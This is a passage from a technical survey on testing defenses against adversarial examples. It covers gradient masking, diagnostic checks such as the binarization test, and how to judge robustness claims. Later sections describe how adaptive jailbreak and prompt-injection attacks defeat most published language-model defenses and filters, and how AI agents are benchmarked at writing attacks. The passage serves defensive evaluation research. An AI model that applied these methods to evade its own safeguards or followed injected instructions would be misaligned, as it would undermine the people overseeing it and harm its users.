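The directions and distances used to plot the loss matter a lot. *DRIFT* plots it on a 41 × 41 grid along two random perpendicular directions, up to 3/255 each way, and takes the smooth surface as evidence that the defense doesn't mask its gradients. But each direction has an ℓ2 length of 1, so the plot covers a neighborhood about as small as the one in the paper's finite-difference check, and almost any surface looks flat at that scale.

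The plot also averages the loss over 128 random draws of the defense's filters and uses the same draws at every grid point. This removes the noise that would affect an attack with fewer draws. A more useful plot would follow the attack's direction, extend to the full budget and use as many draws as the attack does.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues automate some of these inspections with indicators, each of which corresponds to one fault and one kind of fix.

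| Fault | What triggers the indicator | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Use BPDA, or attack the logits |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 nearby points | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image of the run |
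| Unfinished attack | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Attack on a simplified model | The image fools the simplified model but not the full defense | Include every component in the attack |
| Poor local optimum | An unbounded attack fails | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the first two checks before the full attack, because either of the faults they look for would make its results worthless. The next three checks use the records of the full attack. If the checks reveal no fault and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs an unbounded attack on ten images, which is a small version of the large-perturbation test.

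The indicators flagged the original evaluations of all seven flawed defenses in the study. They flagged neither of the two sound evaluations, which tested an ordinary network with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%. Researchers already knew that six of the seven defenses were weak, so those detections mostly show that the indicators can catch known faults. The seventh, a detector called Deep Neural Rejection, is better evidence because nobody had broken it. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 3% after Pintor and colleagues applied the suggested fixes.

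They also applied the rules outside image classification. In an attack on MalConv, a network that detects Windows malware, the indicators showed that the gradient was unavailable and that the attack had found but discarded successful adversarial examples for 12% of the files.

The 10% threshold for an unstable loss seems safe for the models in the study. The two noisy defenses had average changes of 41% and 100%, and no other model exceeded about 3%. But the rule applies only to the loss very close to the image, so it can miss a surface that is smooth there and uneven farther out. Pintor and colleagues warn that a different attack may still succeed when no indicator triggers.

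### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack builds its adversarial examples on another network, so gradient masking in the defense can't stop it directly. If the evaluator has a suitable source network, a transfer attack takes about as much computation as one ordinary attack.

For a transfer attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest first generating examples on the undefended version of the model, trained on the same data. An adversarially trained network is also a good source, and examples that fool several source networks transfer better. The source network should misclassify the examples with high confidence, because an image that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's. The classic case of this check exposing a weak attack is thermometer encoding, where transferred examples fooled the model more often than the original white-box attack did.

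A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence. Uesato and colleagues describe a model with 0% true accuracy whose measured accuracy hardly changed under transfer. Even an unlimited search on the source network might not help, because the two networks can have different weaknesses. In the JPEG evaluation that Pintor and colleagues repeated, adversarial examples made with APGD on the undefended network left the defense with 51% accuracy, while a direct attack with BPDA left it with about 1%.

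### Random sampling

Athalye and colleagues suggest randomly sampling at least 100,000 points within the budget. Carlini and colleagues describe a variant that begins far from the image and, after each success, searches only at smaller distances. They recommend a few hundred thousand samples for each of about a hundred images.

The chance that N samples hit a misclassified region filling a share p of the allowed space is

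1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 100,000 random samples, the chance of finding at least one misclassified point reaches 95% when p, the misclassified fraction of the budget, is about 0.00003. In the rounding example, that fraction was about one forty-sixth, so sampling would find a misclassified point almost at once.

Real images are much harder to search at random. In the linear model from the first section, with n = 3,072 inputs whose weights all have size m, FGSM changes the score by εmn. Changing each input by +ε or −ε at random typically changes the score by εm√n, about 55 times less. If a tenth of FGSM's change is enough to fool the classifier, fewer than one random sample in 50 million will succeed.

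Random sampling will therefore miss most adversarial examples, even on a network with no defense, so finding none provides almost no evidence of robustness. If random sampling finds examples that PGD missed, PGD is working very badly.

### SPSA, Square and Boundary

Gradient-free attacks search more cleverly than random sampling, using only the model's outputs. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates a gradient from pairs of evaluations. Uesato and colleagues apply it to the margin J, the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit, which is negative when the model is wrong. Each step works as follows:

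1. Draw a list v in which every entry is +1 or −1 at random.
2. Evaluate J at x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small fixed distance.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ to get the slope along v, and multiply by v.
4. Repeat for n random lists, average the results, and move x in the direction that lowers J.

The estimated gradient is

g = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ · [ J(x + δvᵢ) − J(x − δvᵢ) ] / 2δ

Backpropagation computes the slope at a single point, while SPSA compares two points a finite distance apart, so it can detect a change beyond a flat step. For the rounding classifier, this works only if δ is large enough. At x = 0.47 with δ = 0.01, both points round to 3/7 and the estimate is zero. With δ = 8/255, the upper point rounds to 4/7, and the attack correctly raises x.

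Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to below 10% without differentiating the cleaning procedure. BPDA, a quite different method, had reduced it to 9%. SPSA requires many evaluations, and Carlini and colleagues say its settings can be difficult to tune.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't estimate a gradient. It repeatedly picks a random square patch, changes the pixels inside it by about the full ε, and keeps changes that help the attack. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than an earlier attack. It is also the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, and RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack does better against it than AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks.

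*RobustBlack* (2024) notes that Square varies a lot in performance between models and datasets and can be inefficient for targeted attacks. Pintor and colleagues point out that the RobustBench flag won't catch every flawed evaluation, because adversarial examples are harder to find without a gradient.

SPSA and Square need the model's confidence scores, so a defense that rounds or hides the scores can block these attacks. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label, which gives a defense fewer ways to interfere, but it makes many more queries, often over 100,000 per image. It exposed the masked ℓ2 gradients of the adversarially trained MNIST network.

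For a robust model with useful gradients, a gradient-free attack should do slightly worse than PGD on nearly every image. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found this pattern in a network trained partly on unlabeled images. The network's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, and 61.1% under PGD. SPSA used a batch of 8,192 for each of 40 steps, or at least 327,680 evaluations per image. The paper also compared the final margins image by image and found few images on which SPSA did better.

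### Why randomness defeats gradient-free attacks

According to Carlini and colleagues, randomized models are the most common kind of model on which gradient-free attacks fail. Each query uses a new random draw, so the attacker can't tell whether the perturbation or the draw changed the output. The Square Attack may keep a useless change after one lucky draw, and the Boundary Attack may treat a point as being across the decision boundary when it isn't.

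For SPSA, the effect is easy to calculate. If each measurement of J has an independent random error of typical size σ, the error in one estimated slope is

σ / (√2 · δ)

If the loss has noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 and the inputs are shifted by δ = 0.01 in each direction, the finite-difference estimate has a standard deviation of about 7. Reducing that to 0.1 would take some 5,000 pairs of evaluations for each step of the attack. A larger δ reduces the noise but misses finer detail in the loss. Backpropagation doesn't divide by δ, so averaging its gradients with EOT often needs far fewer draws.

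An evaluator who controls the code can use the same random draw for both evaluations in a pair, which cancels much of the noise. Otherwise, a worse result from Square or SPSA than from PGD is little evidence about a randomized defense. *DRIFT* reports 80.95% accuracy for one network under Square and 53.78% under PGD with EOT at the same budget. The noise may explain some of this gap, although the paper also describes the attackers in Square's group as unaware of the defense. Either way, the Square result does not show that PGD with EOT found most of the adversarial examples.

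### The binarization test

With any of these checks, an evaluator whose attacks all fail can't tell whether adversarial examples exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a binarization test, which plants an adversarial example within the claimed ε. The large-perturbation test also guarantees that one exists, but only at a much larger perturbation budget.

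The test keeps every layer of the defended network except the last and builds a new two-class problem around each test image x:

1. Sample points well inside the budget, closer to x than some fraction of ε, and add x itself. Label them 0.
2. Sample one or more points at distance exactly ε. Label them 1.
3. Run all the points through the network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
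4. Train a new linear last layer to separate the two groups. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
5. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover a similar range to the original ones. Otherwise, the test could remove or create numerical problems such as saturation.
6. Run the original attack from x, with its original settings and budget, and record whether it finds an image labeled 1.

Every point from step 2 is a valid adversarial example for the new classifier, so a strong attack should succeed on nearly every image. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The ensemble defense from the previous section failed this test with a score of about 0.6.

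They also run a random attack with about as many samples as the original attack has steps, to measure the test's difficulty. If images labeled 1 fill 1.4% of the allowed space, 100 random samples will include at least one about 75% of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence that the original attack is strong. Sampling more points in step 1 or moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted example makes the test harder.

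A good attack can fail a test that is too hard, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack nearly always succeeds. The attack passes if it then does far better than random sampling. Because the evaluator can adjust the settings somewhat in the attack's favor, a report should also include the score for random sampling.

#### What the test caught

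The test flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations of published defenses. One of the 11 was of a defense by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken. The original attack scored 0.04, meaning it found the planted example on only 4% of images. It failed because the evaluation code kept updating the averages that batch normalization layers use to rescale a network's internal values. These averages should stay fixed after training, and updating them changed the model during the attack. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0. The defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

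If a defense has a detector, an attack must pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts. A weak attack can pass this version by ignoring the detector, so in the inverted version the attack must find planted examples that the detector rejects. The original attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

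#### Two false passes

One of the two weak evaluations that passed had a bug outside the attack itself. Sen and colleagues' code attacked the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so on images the model already got wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The bug had no effect in the binarization test because the classifier there labels every starting image correctly.

The other was the evaluation of Feature Scatter, which also passed the large-perturbation test. Random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make their test harder by adjusting it. They suspect far more points inside the budget would have helped. The new last layer might also have removed part of the problem, because PGD's difficulty with Feature Scatter comes from an imbalance between the scores of the original classes.

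A failed test doesn't always mean that the measured accuracy is far off. Four of the improved attacks also scored below 0.95, even though they broke the defenses they targeted. The test needs changes for models that don't end in a linear layer, such as nearest-neighbor classifiers, and it may be impossible for some architectures.

### Automated tools from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which runs implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best results. This helps evaluators avoid poor implementations and unfair comparisons between attacks given different amounts of computation. The top-ranked attack may still fail against a new defense that interferes with it in a way none of the benchmark models did.

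*Auto-ART*, from April 2026, includes a quick screen for gradient masking before the expensive attacks. It flags a model if at least two of these three signals appear:

- an average gradient length above 0.1
- a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results
- a gradient that changes by more than 0.1 when the input gets a little noise

The screen caught 92% (about 11) of the 12 setups with known masking. Without the gradient-length signal, it caught 67%. Measuring the gradient length took 3.1 seconds on a large CIFAR-10 network, compared with 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack.

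The 92% is probably too optimistic, because *Auto-ART* chose the gradient-length threshold using the same 12 setups. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate on a separate set of models without gradient masking. The gradient length exceeded 0.1 for two of ten RobustBench models, but the paper gives no independent evidence that either model masks its gradients.

Gradient length is also a strange signal to rely on. A rounding defense has a gradient of zero, so it would never exceed the threshold. The median length that *DRIFT* treats as a sign of healthy gradients is almost 17 times the threshold. A suitable threshold depends on the dataset and the loss, and *Auto-ART* tested its threshold only on CIFAR-10.

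Language models can also try to write the adaptive attack. *Auto-ART* cites a 2025 benchmark, AutoAdvExBench, in which the best agent broke 75% of defenses written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. Another model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. These results are for models from early 2025. A successful attack by such an agent is as easy to verify as any other, but a failed one, like a failed PGD run, may mean either that the defense is robust or that the attack was too weak.

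### Comparing the checks

| Check | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step against iterative attack | One gradient per image | An iterative attack that gets stuck or moves the wrong way | Faults that weaken both attacks |
| Fixed randomness | One attack without averaging | A second fault besides the noise | Attacks that overfit to the fixed draw |
| Doubled iterations | Twice the original attack | Too few steps | Zero, noisy or misleading gradients |
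| Loss plot | Dozens to thousands of evaluations per image | Plateaus, spikes and reversed gradients | Anything outside the plotted directions and distances |
| Six indicators | Ten images and the records of one run | Six known faults, including coding errors | Unfamiliar faults and unevenness at larger distances |
| Large-perturbation test | One attack per budget | Gradients that are useless everywhere | Attacks that fail only near the image |
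| Transfer attack | One attack on another network, which may need training | Examples that the white-box attack missed | Weaknesses that the two networks don't share |
| Random sampling | 100,000 or more evaluations per image | Large misclassified regions | Almost all small ones |
| SPSA, Square or Boundary | Up to hundreds of thousands of evaluations per image | Masked gradients in deterministic defenses | Many faults in randomized defenses |
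| Binarization test | A new last layer and another attack for each image, plus programming | Attacks too weak at the claimed budget | Wrong labels passed to the attack, and weak attacks when the test is too easy |

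## Judging a claim of robustness

Someone judging a defense often has only the paper and perhaps its code. They can rarely measure the true robust accuracy from these, but they can usually tell whether the designers made a claim that an attack could refute and how hard the designers tried to refute it.

| What the paper should contain | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|
| A threat model: the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits | No experiment can confirm or refute the claim |
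| A specific claim, such as 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under ℓ∞ | Readers can't tell which result would count against it |
| An adaptive attack on the complete defense | The true accuracy may be far lower |
| The worst case for each image, over all attacks | The reported accuracy may be higher than the paper's own results support |
| The code and weights behind the results | Outsiders can't easily check the attack |

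A defense's robustness can't be judged unless its paper states a threat model and makes a specific claim. The next most serious flaw is a weak adaptive attack, because readers can't tell from the paper how far a stronger one would lower the accuracy. A missing worst-case accuracy figure is easier to fix, since the designers can compute it from results they already have.

### A claim that an attack could refute

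A threat model should limit the inputs an attacker may submit, but not how the attacker finds them. For example, it can cap perturbations at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, but it should not restrict the attacker to ten steps of PGD. It should also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, following Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and Wagner tested defenses against an uninformed attacker in 2017, but only to show that some failed even then. They later discouraged others from citing their paper to justify such tests.

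The defender may still keep some things secret, but Carlini and colleagues ask that any secret be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for every prediction meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Hiding a model's weights gives limited protection. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public image models and sent the resulting pictures to commercial systems that answer questions about images. In two sets of tests across six systems, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

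Careful wording matters most for a defense that interferes with gradients on purpose. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, designed one for classifiers that people can query but not inspect. It alters the probabilities the classifier returns, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them moves in a poor direction. Let f be the gap between the two largest true probabilities and f̃ the same gap in the altered ones. The defense looks for altered probabilities that minimize

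⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩

while staying within a set distance of the true ones and keeping the same top label. If this product is negative, a small step that follows the gradient to shrink the visible gap widens the real one.

This defense masks gradients by design, which is legitimate under a threat model where the attacker sees only probabilities. It is meant to make attacks that use those probabilities need more queries, and the results can support that claim without supporting a broader one. Because the defense never changes the top label, the defended classifier has the same adversarial examples as the original. The Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, gets the same labels with or without the defense, and a transfer attack succeeds equally often. Javeri and colleagues concentrate on attacks that use probabilities because these are generally stronger, but an attacker facing this defense can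 switch to attacks that don't use them.

A claim should also include the accuracy on unaltered inputs, because a detector that catches every attack by rejecting half the normal images is of little use. If a defense can reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how the rejection threshold affects accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### The worst case for each image

Papers often test several attacks and report the accuracy under the strongest attack. In the invented example below, three attacks target the same ten images, and a cross marks each image that an attack breaks.

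| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |
| Transfer | × | | × | | | | × | | | | 70% |
| Square | | × | | | × | | | × | | | 70% |
| Any of the three | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | 20% |

PGD is the best single attack and leaves 40% accuracy, but the three together leave 20%. In symbols, let c(x, a) be 1 if the defense labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

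meanₓ minₐ c(x, a) ≤ minₐ meanₓ c(x, a)

The left side is the accuracy when the strongest attack is chosen separately for each image, and the right side is the accuracy under the one attack that is strongest overall. The two are equal only if one attack breaks every image that any of the others can break.

Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the worst case. A wide gap like the one in the table therefore means that the headline figure needs correcting, and it is also a sign that PGD may be working poorly. The worst-case figure also makes it easier to compare two defenses under the same threat model. Without it, a paper may conclude that one defense is better against PGD and the other against Square, which doesn't show which is more robust.

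A randomized defense's random errors can make useless attacks look successful. Suppose a defense mislabels each unaltered image 5% of the time. Twenty useless attacks, each scored once, would appear to break 64% of the images (1 − 0.95²⁰). The evaluator should therefore rescore every apparent success on new random draws before counting it. If the threat model lets an attacker resubmit an image until the defense makes a mistake, these random errors are a real weakness, and the paper should report them separately.

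### Thirteen defenses, most of them tested adaptively

An adaptive attack is supposed to find the weak point of one particular defense. By 2020 most defense designers knew they were expected to try one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and showed that every one was much less robust than originally claimed. None of the attacks needed a new technique. The designers of twelve defenses replied and confirmed the results.

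Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues write that nearly all the original evaluations included adaptive attacks, but their appendices describe four of the thirteen papers as having no explicit adaptive evaluation. They also chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail. The more useful finding is the ways in which capable researchers' attacks on their own defenses were inadequate.

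#### A loss that could rise without helping the attack

Asymmetrical adversarial training, by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, puts detectors behind an ordinary classifier, one for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each detector is trained on adversarial examples. If the classifier labels an image "dog", the "dog" detector scores the image, and the defense rejects the image if the score is too low.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first expected this defense to hold. It was simple, they saw no reason in its parts to suspect masked gradients, and its designers had attacked the classifier and detectors together. An unbounded attack on a single detector also produced recognizable images of that detector's class.

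The designers' attack first made the classifier give a wrong answer. It then tried to raise

maxᵢ≠ᵧ hᵢ(x′)

where y is the true class and hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i. This is the highest score from any wrong class's detector, but the defense consults only the detector for the class that the classifier has chosen. Suppose the attack has turned a cat into a "dog" for the classifier, while the highest wrong score comes from the "horse" detector. The attack then spends its perturbation budget making the image look more like a horse. The loss keeps rising, and the "dog" detector still rejects the image.

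Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even maximizing it perfectly could fail to produce a successful attack. Their replacement picks one wrong class t, pushes the classifier's output toward t, and then raises only hₜ. It repeats this for all nine wrong classes, using 100 PGD steps for each, and keeps the best result. At a budget of 8/255, with the detectors rejecting 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

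A second version of the defense had no separate classifier and answered with the class that had the highest detector score. The original attack again raised the highest wrong score, but it could do this by raising all ten scores equally, which left the answer unchanged. The new attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training. Because the original attack's loss could fail even with an unlimited budget, a large-perturbation test of that attack on the full defense might have exposed the problem. The unbounded attack on one detector could not have exposed it, because it used a different loss on only part of the defense.

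#### An unbounded attack that fell short

The other case is a speech recognition detector by Yang and colleagues. It transcribes a whole recording and then the first part on its own. For an ordinary recording, the second transcript should match the beginning of the first. The designers expected that the two would not match for an adversarial recording.

The detector was tested against three adaptive attacks, one of them close to what Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues would have chosen. They were still confident that something was wrong, because an attack with no limit on distortion didn't always fool the detector.

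They could not confirm the cause, because the designers had not released the attack code. When they wrote their own version, the most important detail was the target for the partial transcript. Suppose the attacker wants the full transcript to read "the train is late", and the model currently transcribes eight characters from the first half of the recording. The target for that half should be the first eight characters of the attacker's sentence, "the trai". If the attack instead uses the first eight characters of the current full transcript, it may pull the first half toward the original sentence while pulling the whole recording toward the new one.

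The corrected attack targeted the first quarter, half and three quarters of the recording simultaneously, because one version of the detector picks the length of the portion at random. It succeeded on every recording, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for a speech recognizer with no detector. The defense had therefore made the attack only slightly harder.

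#### What the other attempts missed

| Defense | The designers' adaptive attack | What it missed | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup Inference, which blends the input with random other images | Averaged the finished examples from several attacks | The blending, which calls for averaged gradients at every step | Accuracy from 57% to 43.9% |
| ME-Net, which drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | BPDA with random restarts | Averaging over the random choice of pixels | Accuracy from 35% to 15% |
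| The Odds are Odd, which checks how noise changes the output | PGD with EOT | PGD's unusually confident wrong answers, which the detector notices | Detection from 71.4% to 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector with two opposing tests | A loss with four terms | One term probably outweighed the others | Accuracy below 1%, with no detections |
| A generative classifier that adds four scores per class | An attack on all the components together | Only one score had much influence | Accuracy of 1% |

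Several of these attempts reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense. ME-Net's designers, for instance, used BPDA as Athalye and colleagues had, but left out the averaging that an attack on a randomized defense also needs. A grader should therefore look for an explanation of why the attack suits this defense, not just the name of a respected technique. The new attacks were usually simpler than the originals, which made their failures easier to diagnose.

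Weak attacks also made adversarial training less effective. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under the new attack, while the same network with adversarial training alone kept over 40%. Two years earlier, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had also reduced robustness.

### What AutoAttack can and cannot replace

AutoAttack makes results depend less on the attacker's skill by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and the other with the DLR loss. The third, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. Since there is almost nothing to tune, two teams that test the same deterministic model should get nearly the same accuracy.

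A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues give the reason as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that blocks it without being robust. For example, rounding the input makes the gradient zero for AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks, and random noise hinders its fourth attack, Square. A defense that combined the two could weaken all four attacks without removing any adversarial examples.

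AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defenses. It only partly broke two of them, which the hand-designed attacks broke completely. It also can't run directly on many detectors, because it doesn't account for rejected inputs. More recently, it greatly overestimated the robustness of the ensemble defense.

The results of adaptive attacks are hard to compare, which is a serious drawback. If one team's attack leaves its defense with 50% accuracy and another team's leaves a different defense with 40%, the first defense may be better, or the first team may have tried less hard. Designers also have a reason to stop early, because every improvement to the attack makes their defense look worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses for language models and warned that their figures don't necessarily allow comparisons between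 those defenses.

Standardizing the attack equalizes the effort spent on each model, but AutoAttack may be almost optimal against one model and far from optimal against another, so its ranking can still be wrong. A sensible paper reports both the accuracy under AutoAttack, which lets readers compare the defense with others, and the accuracy when an image counts as correct only if every attack tried fails on it. The second figure should support the robustness claim.

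Designers can also show how hard they tried to break a defense by describing the attacks that failed and the reasons for each change, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did. When they attacked asymmetrical adversarial training, they doubled the steps to 200 and used ten random restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They gave this result, along with the simplicity of both the defense and the attack, as a reason to think that little vulnerability remained undiscovered. Their conclusion is still a judgment, but others can examine the reasons for it.

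### Code and weights

Letting someone else write an adaptive attack is the quickest way to settle doubts about the original one. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release the exact weights they evaluated and a one-line script that runs the complete defense on an input. SABRE shows why the exact version matters, since its last public code could not have produced the published results.

Releasing code does not always make a defense easy to check. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 varied papers on adversarial defenses with public code and could reproduce only 46 of them, or 22%. The code for most of the others would not run after a few hours' work, because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. The results in those papers may still be correct, but checking them takes a lot of time. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding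 the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them.

### What a certificate adds

Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound because it proves that no adversarial example exists within ε of a particular image. If a certificate covers 40% of the test images and the best attack leaves 55% accuracy, robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

Masked gradients can't mislead a valid certificate, as the rounding classifier shows. Take two gray values whose correct label is "dark", 0.40 and 0.47, and a budget of 8/255. PGD without random starts reports both as robust, because the gradient is zero. A certificate instead considers everything the attacker could submit:

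| Input | Values within the budget | After rounding | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.369 to 0.431 | 3/7 | "dark" |
| 0.47 | 0.439 to 0.501 | 3/7 or 4/7 | "dark" or "bright" |

The first input is certainly robust and the second certainly isn't. Checking every possibility is quick with one input value and eight levels, but infeasible for a large network, so practical methods calculate a range that is sure to contain all the outputs. This range is usually wider than the true range, so these methods fail to certify some images that are in fact robust.

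Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible. In 2019, however, most certification methods worked only on networks designed for them, and the best uncertified defenses had far higher estimated robustness. They also point out that a certificate covers only the images checked. Certified accuracy on 10,000 test images therefore does not guarantee robustness on a new image, whereas a cryptographic proof covers every message.

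A certificate is also only as meaningful as its threat model. The MNIST model certified at ε = 0.4 kept the original labels on perturbed digits that people read differently. A grader given a certified figure doesn't have to ask whether the attack was strong enough, but must still judge whether ε and the norm were sensible choices.

### Systems without a pixel budget

Defenses for language models face two main threats. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get content the model should refuse to produce. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user. Designers often test these defenses on a fixed collection of old attacks, which is a weaker test than most image defenses were getting by 2020.

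Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve such defenses, adapting and scaling up their methods for each one. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defenses, which change the prompt, had stopped all but about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against them more than 95% of the time.

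Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable even without a defense. Text is made of separate words and symbols, so an attacker can't take a tiny step along a gradient. Masked gradients are therefore not the main reason these attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, and more than 500 people took part in their competition. As with images, it is a mistake to treat a failed search for an attack as evidence that none exists.

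*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that these newer problems are also less clearly defined. A wrong label is easy to recognize when the perturbation is at most 8/255, but people can disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful.

Later work supports adaptive testing but doesn't suggest that every defense fails. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested prompt-injection defenses on an agent, a model that can use tools such as email. Five defenses stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks got through four of them. The fifth, Progent, restricts what the agent is allowed to do. Such a restriction can hold even when the injected instruction misleads the model, so it has something in common with a certificate.

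Evaluators can still easily adapt an attack to only part of a defense. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports adaptive tests of a prompt-injection filter made of several detectors. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before they were adapted to it and none afterwards. In another test, the complete filter caught all 20 inputs that had evaded a different detector. That is encouraging, but those inputs were aimed only at that detector, and an attacker who knows about the whole filter would aim at all of it.

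Researchers sometimes leave out an adaptive attack because it achieves little. *APEX* (2026), a defense for language-model agents, reports 0% attack success under adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. Its designers also tried *AutoDojo*'s attack on a third, found that it hardly improved on the original attacks, and omitted that setting from the main results. They disclose this and say that stronger attacks are needed there. But a grader should want to see such a result, because a small improvement can be a sign that the attack was adapted badly. It was a sign of this with Mixup Inference, where the designers' adaptive attack left 57% accuracy and an attack that ignored the defense left 63.4%.

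#### Privacy defenses

The same problem affects defenses against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data. With a face-recognition model, the attacker searches an image generator's possible outputs for a picture that the model identifies as a particular person. A separate classifier then tests whether the picture really resembles that person.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* made two simple changes to the standard attack, using a different loss and a learning rate ten times higher. On a dataset of celebrity faces, these changes raised the models' measured leakage by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. For a defense called NegLS, the share of successful reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. With no defense, it rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, so the standard attack had been too weak even against undefended models.

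The scoring was also unreliable. For one adversarially trained model, the usual scoring classifier recognized 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained one recognized 90.1% of the same images, and either could be wrong. Scoring an attack on an image classifier avoids this problem, because the attack succeeds if the classifier's label is wrong.

#### A substitute for the very large budget

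The large-perturbation test works because at ε = 1 a successful input certainly exists and is easy to describe. More computation doesn't guarantee that one exists. A secure system could withstand any number of queries, so an attack's failure wouldn't show that the attack was faulty. But if the attacker keeps the best attempt so far, extra queries can't lower the success rate, so a drop would still reveal a fault.

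For prompt injection, an evaluator could let the attack rewrite the user's request as well as the outside material the agent reads. A useful agent does what its user asks, so if the attacker's goal is something the agent would do on request, a successful input exists. An automated attack that can't find one is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The same reasoning applies to image classifiers, where an attack with no limit on its changes could replace a photograph of a frog with one of a truck.

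The large-perturbation test has no obvious equivalent for jailbreaks, because a well-defended model might refuse forbidden requests however they are worded. An evaluator can still check that the attack works on the undefended model, then gradually strengthen the defense and see where the attack begins to fail. This can reveal a broken attack, but a failure is less informative than one at ε = 1, where a successful attack is guaranteed to exist.

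For model inversion, the evaluator could start the attack's search at the generator's closest match to a real training photograph. If that match is recognizable and the attack moves away from it, the attack's loss is misleading. The evaluator can test the judge separately on real photographs of the same people, since a judge that fails to recognize them can't measure leakage.

### AI agents as attackers

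Many of these evaluations fail because nobody has the time to write a good attack for each new defense. AI agents could write these attacks instead. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents attack 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent gets the defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to write an attack that stays within the usual ℓ∞ budget. It succeeds if the attack reduces accuracy to less than half its normal level.

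In the preprint, the agents worked through four steps. The table gives the number of the 51 published defenses on which the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed each step.

| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

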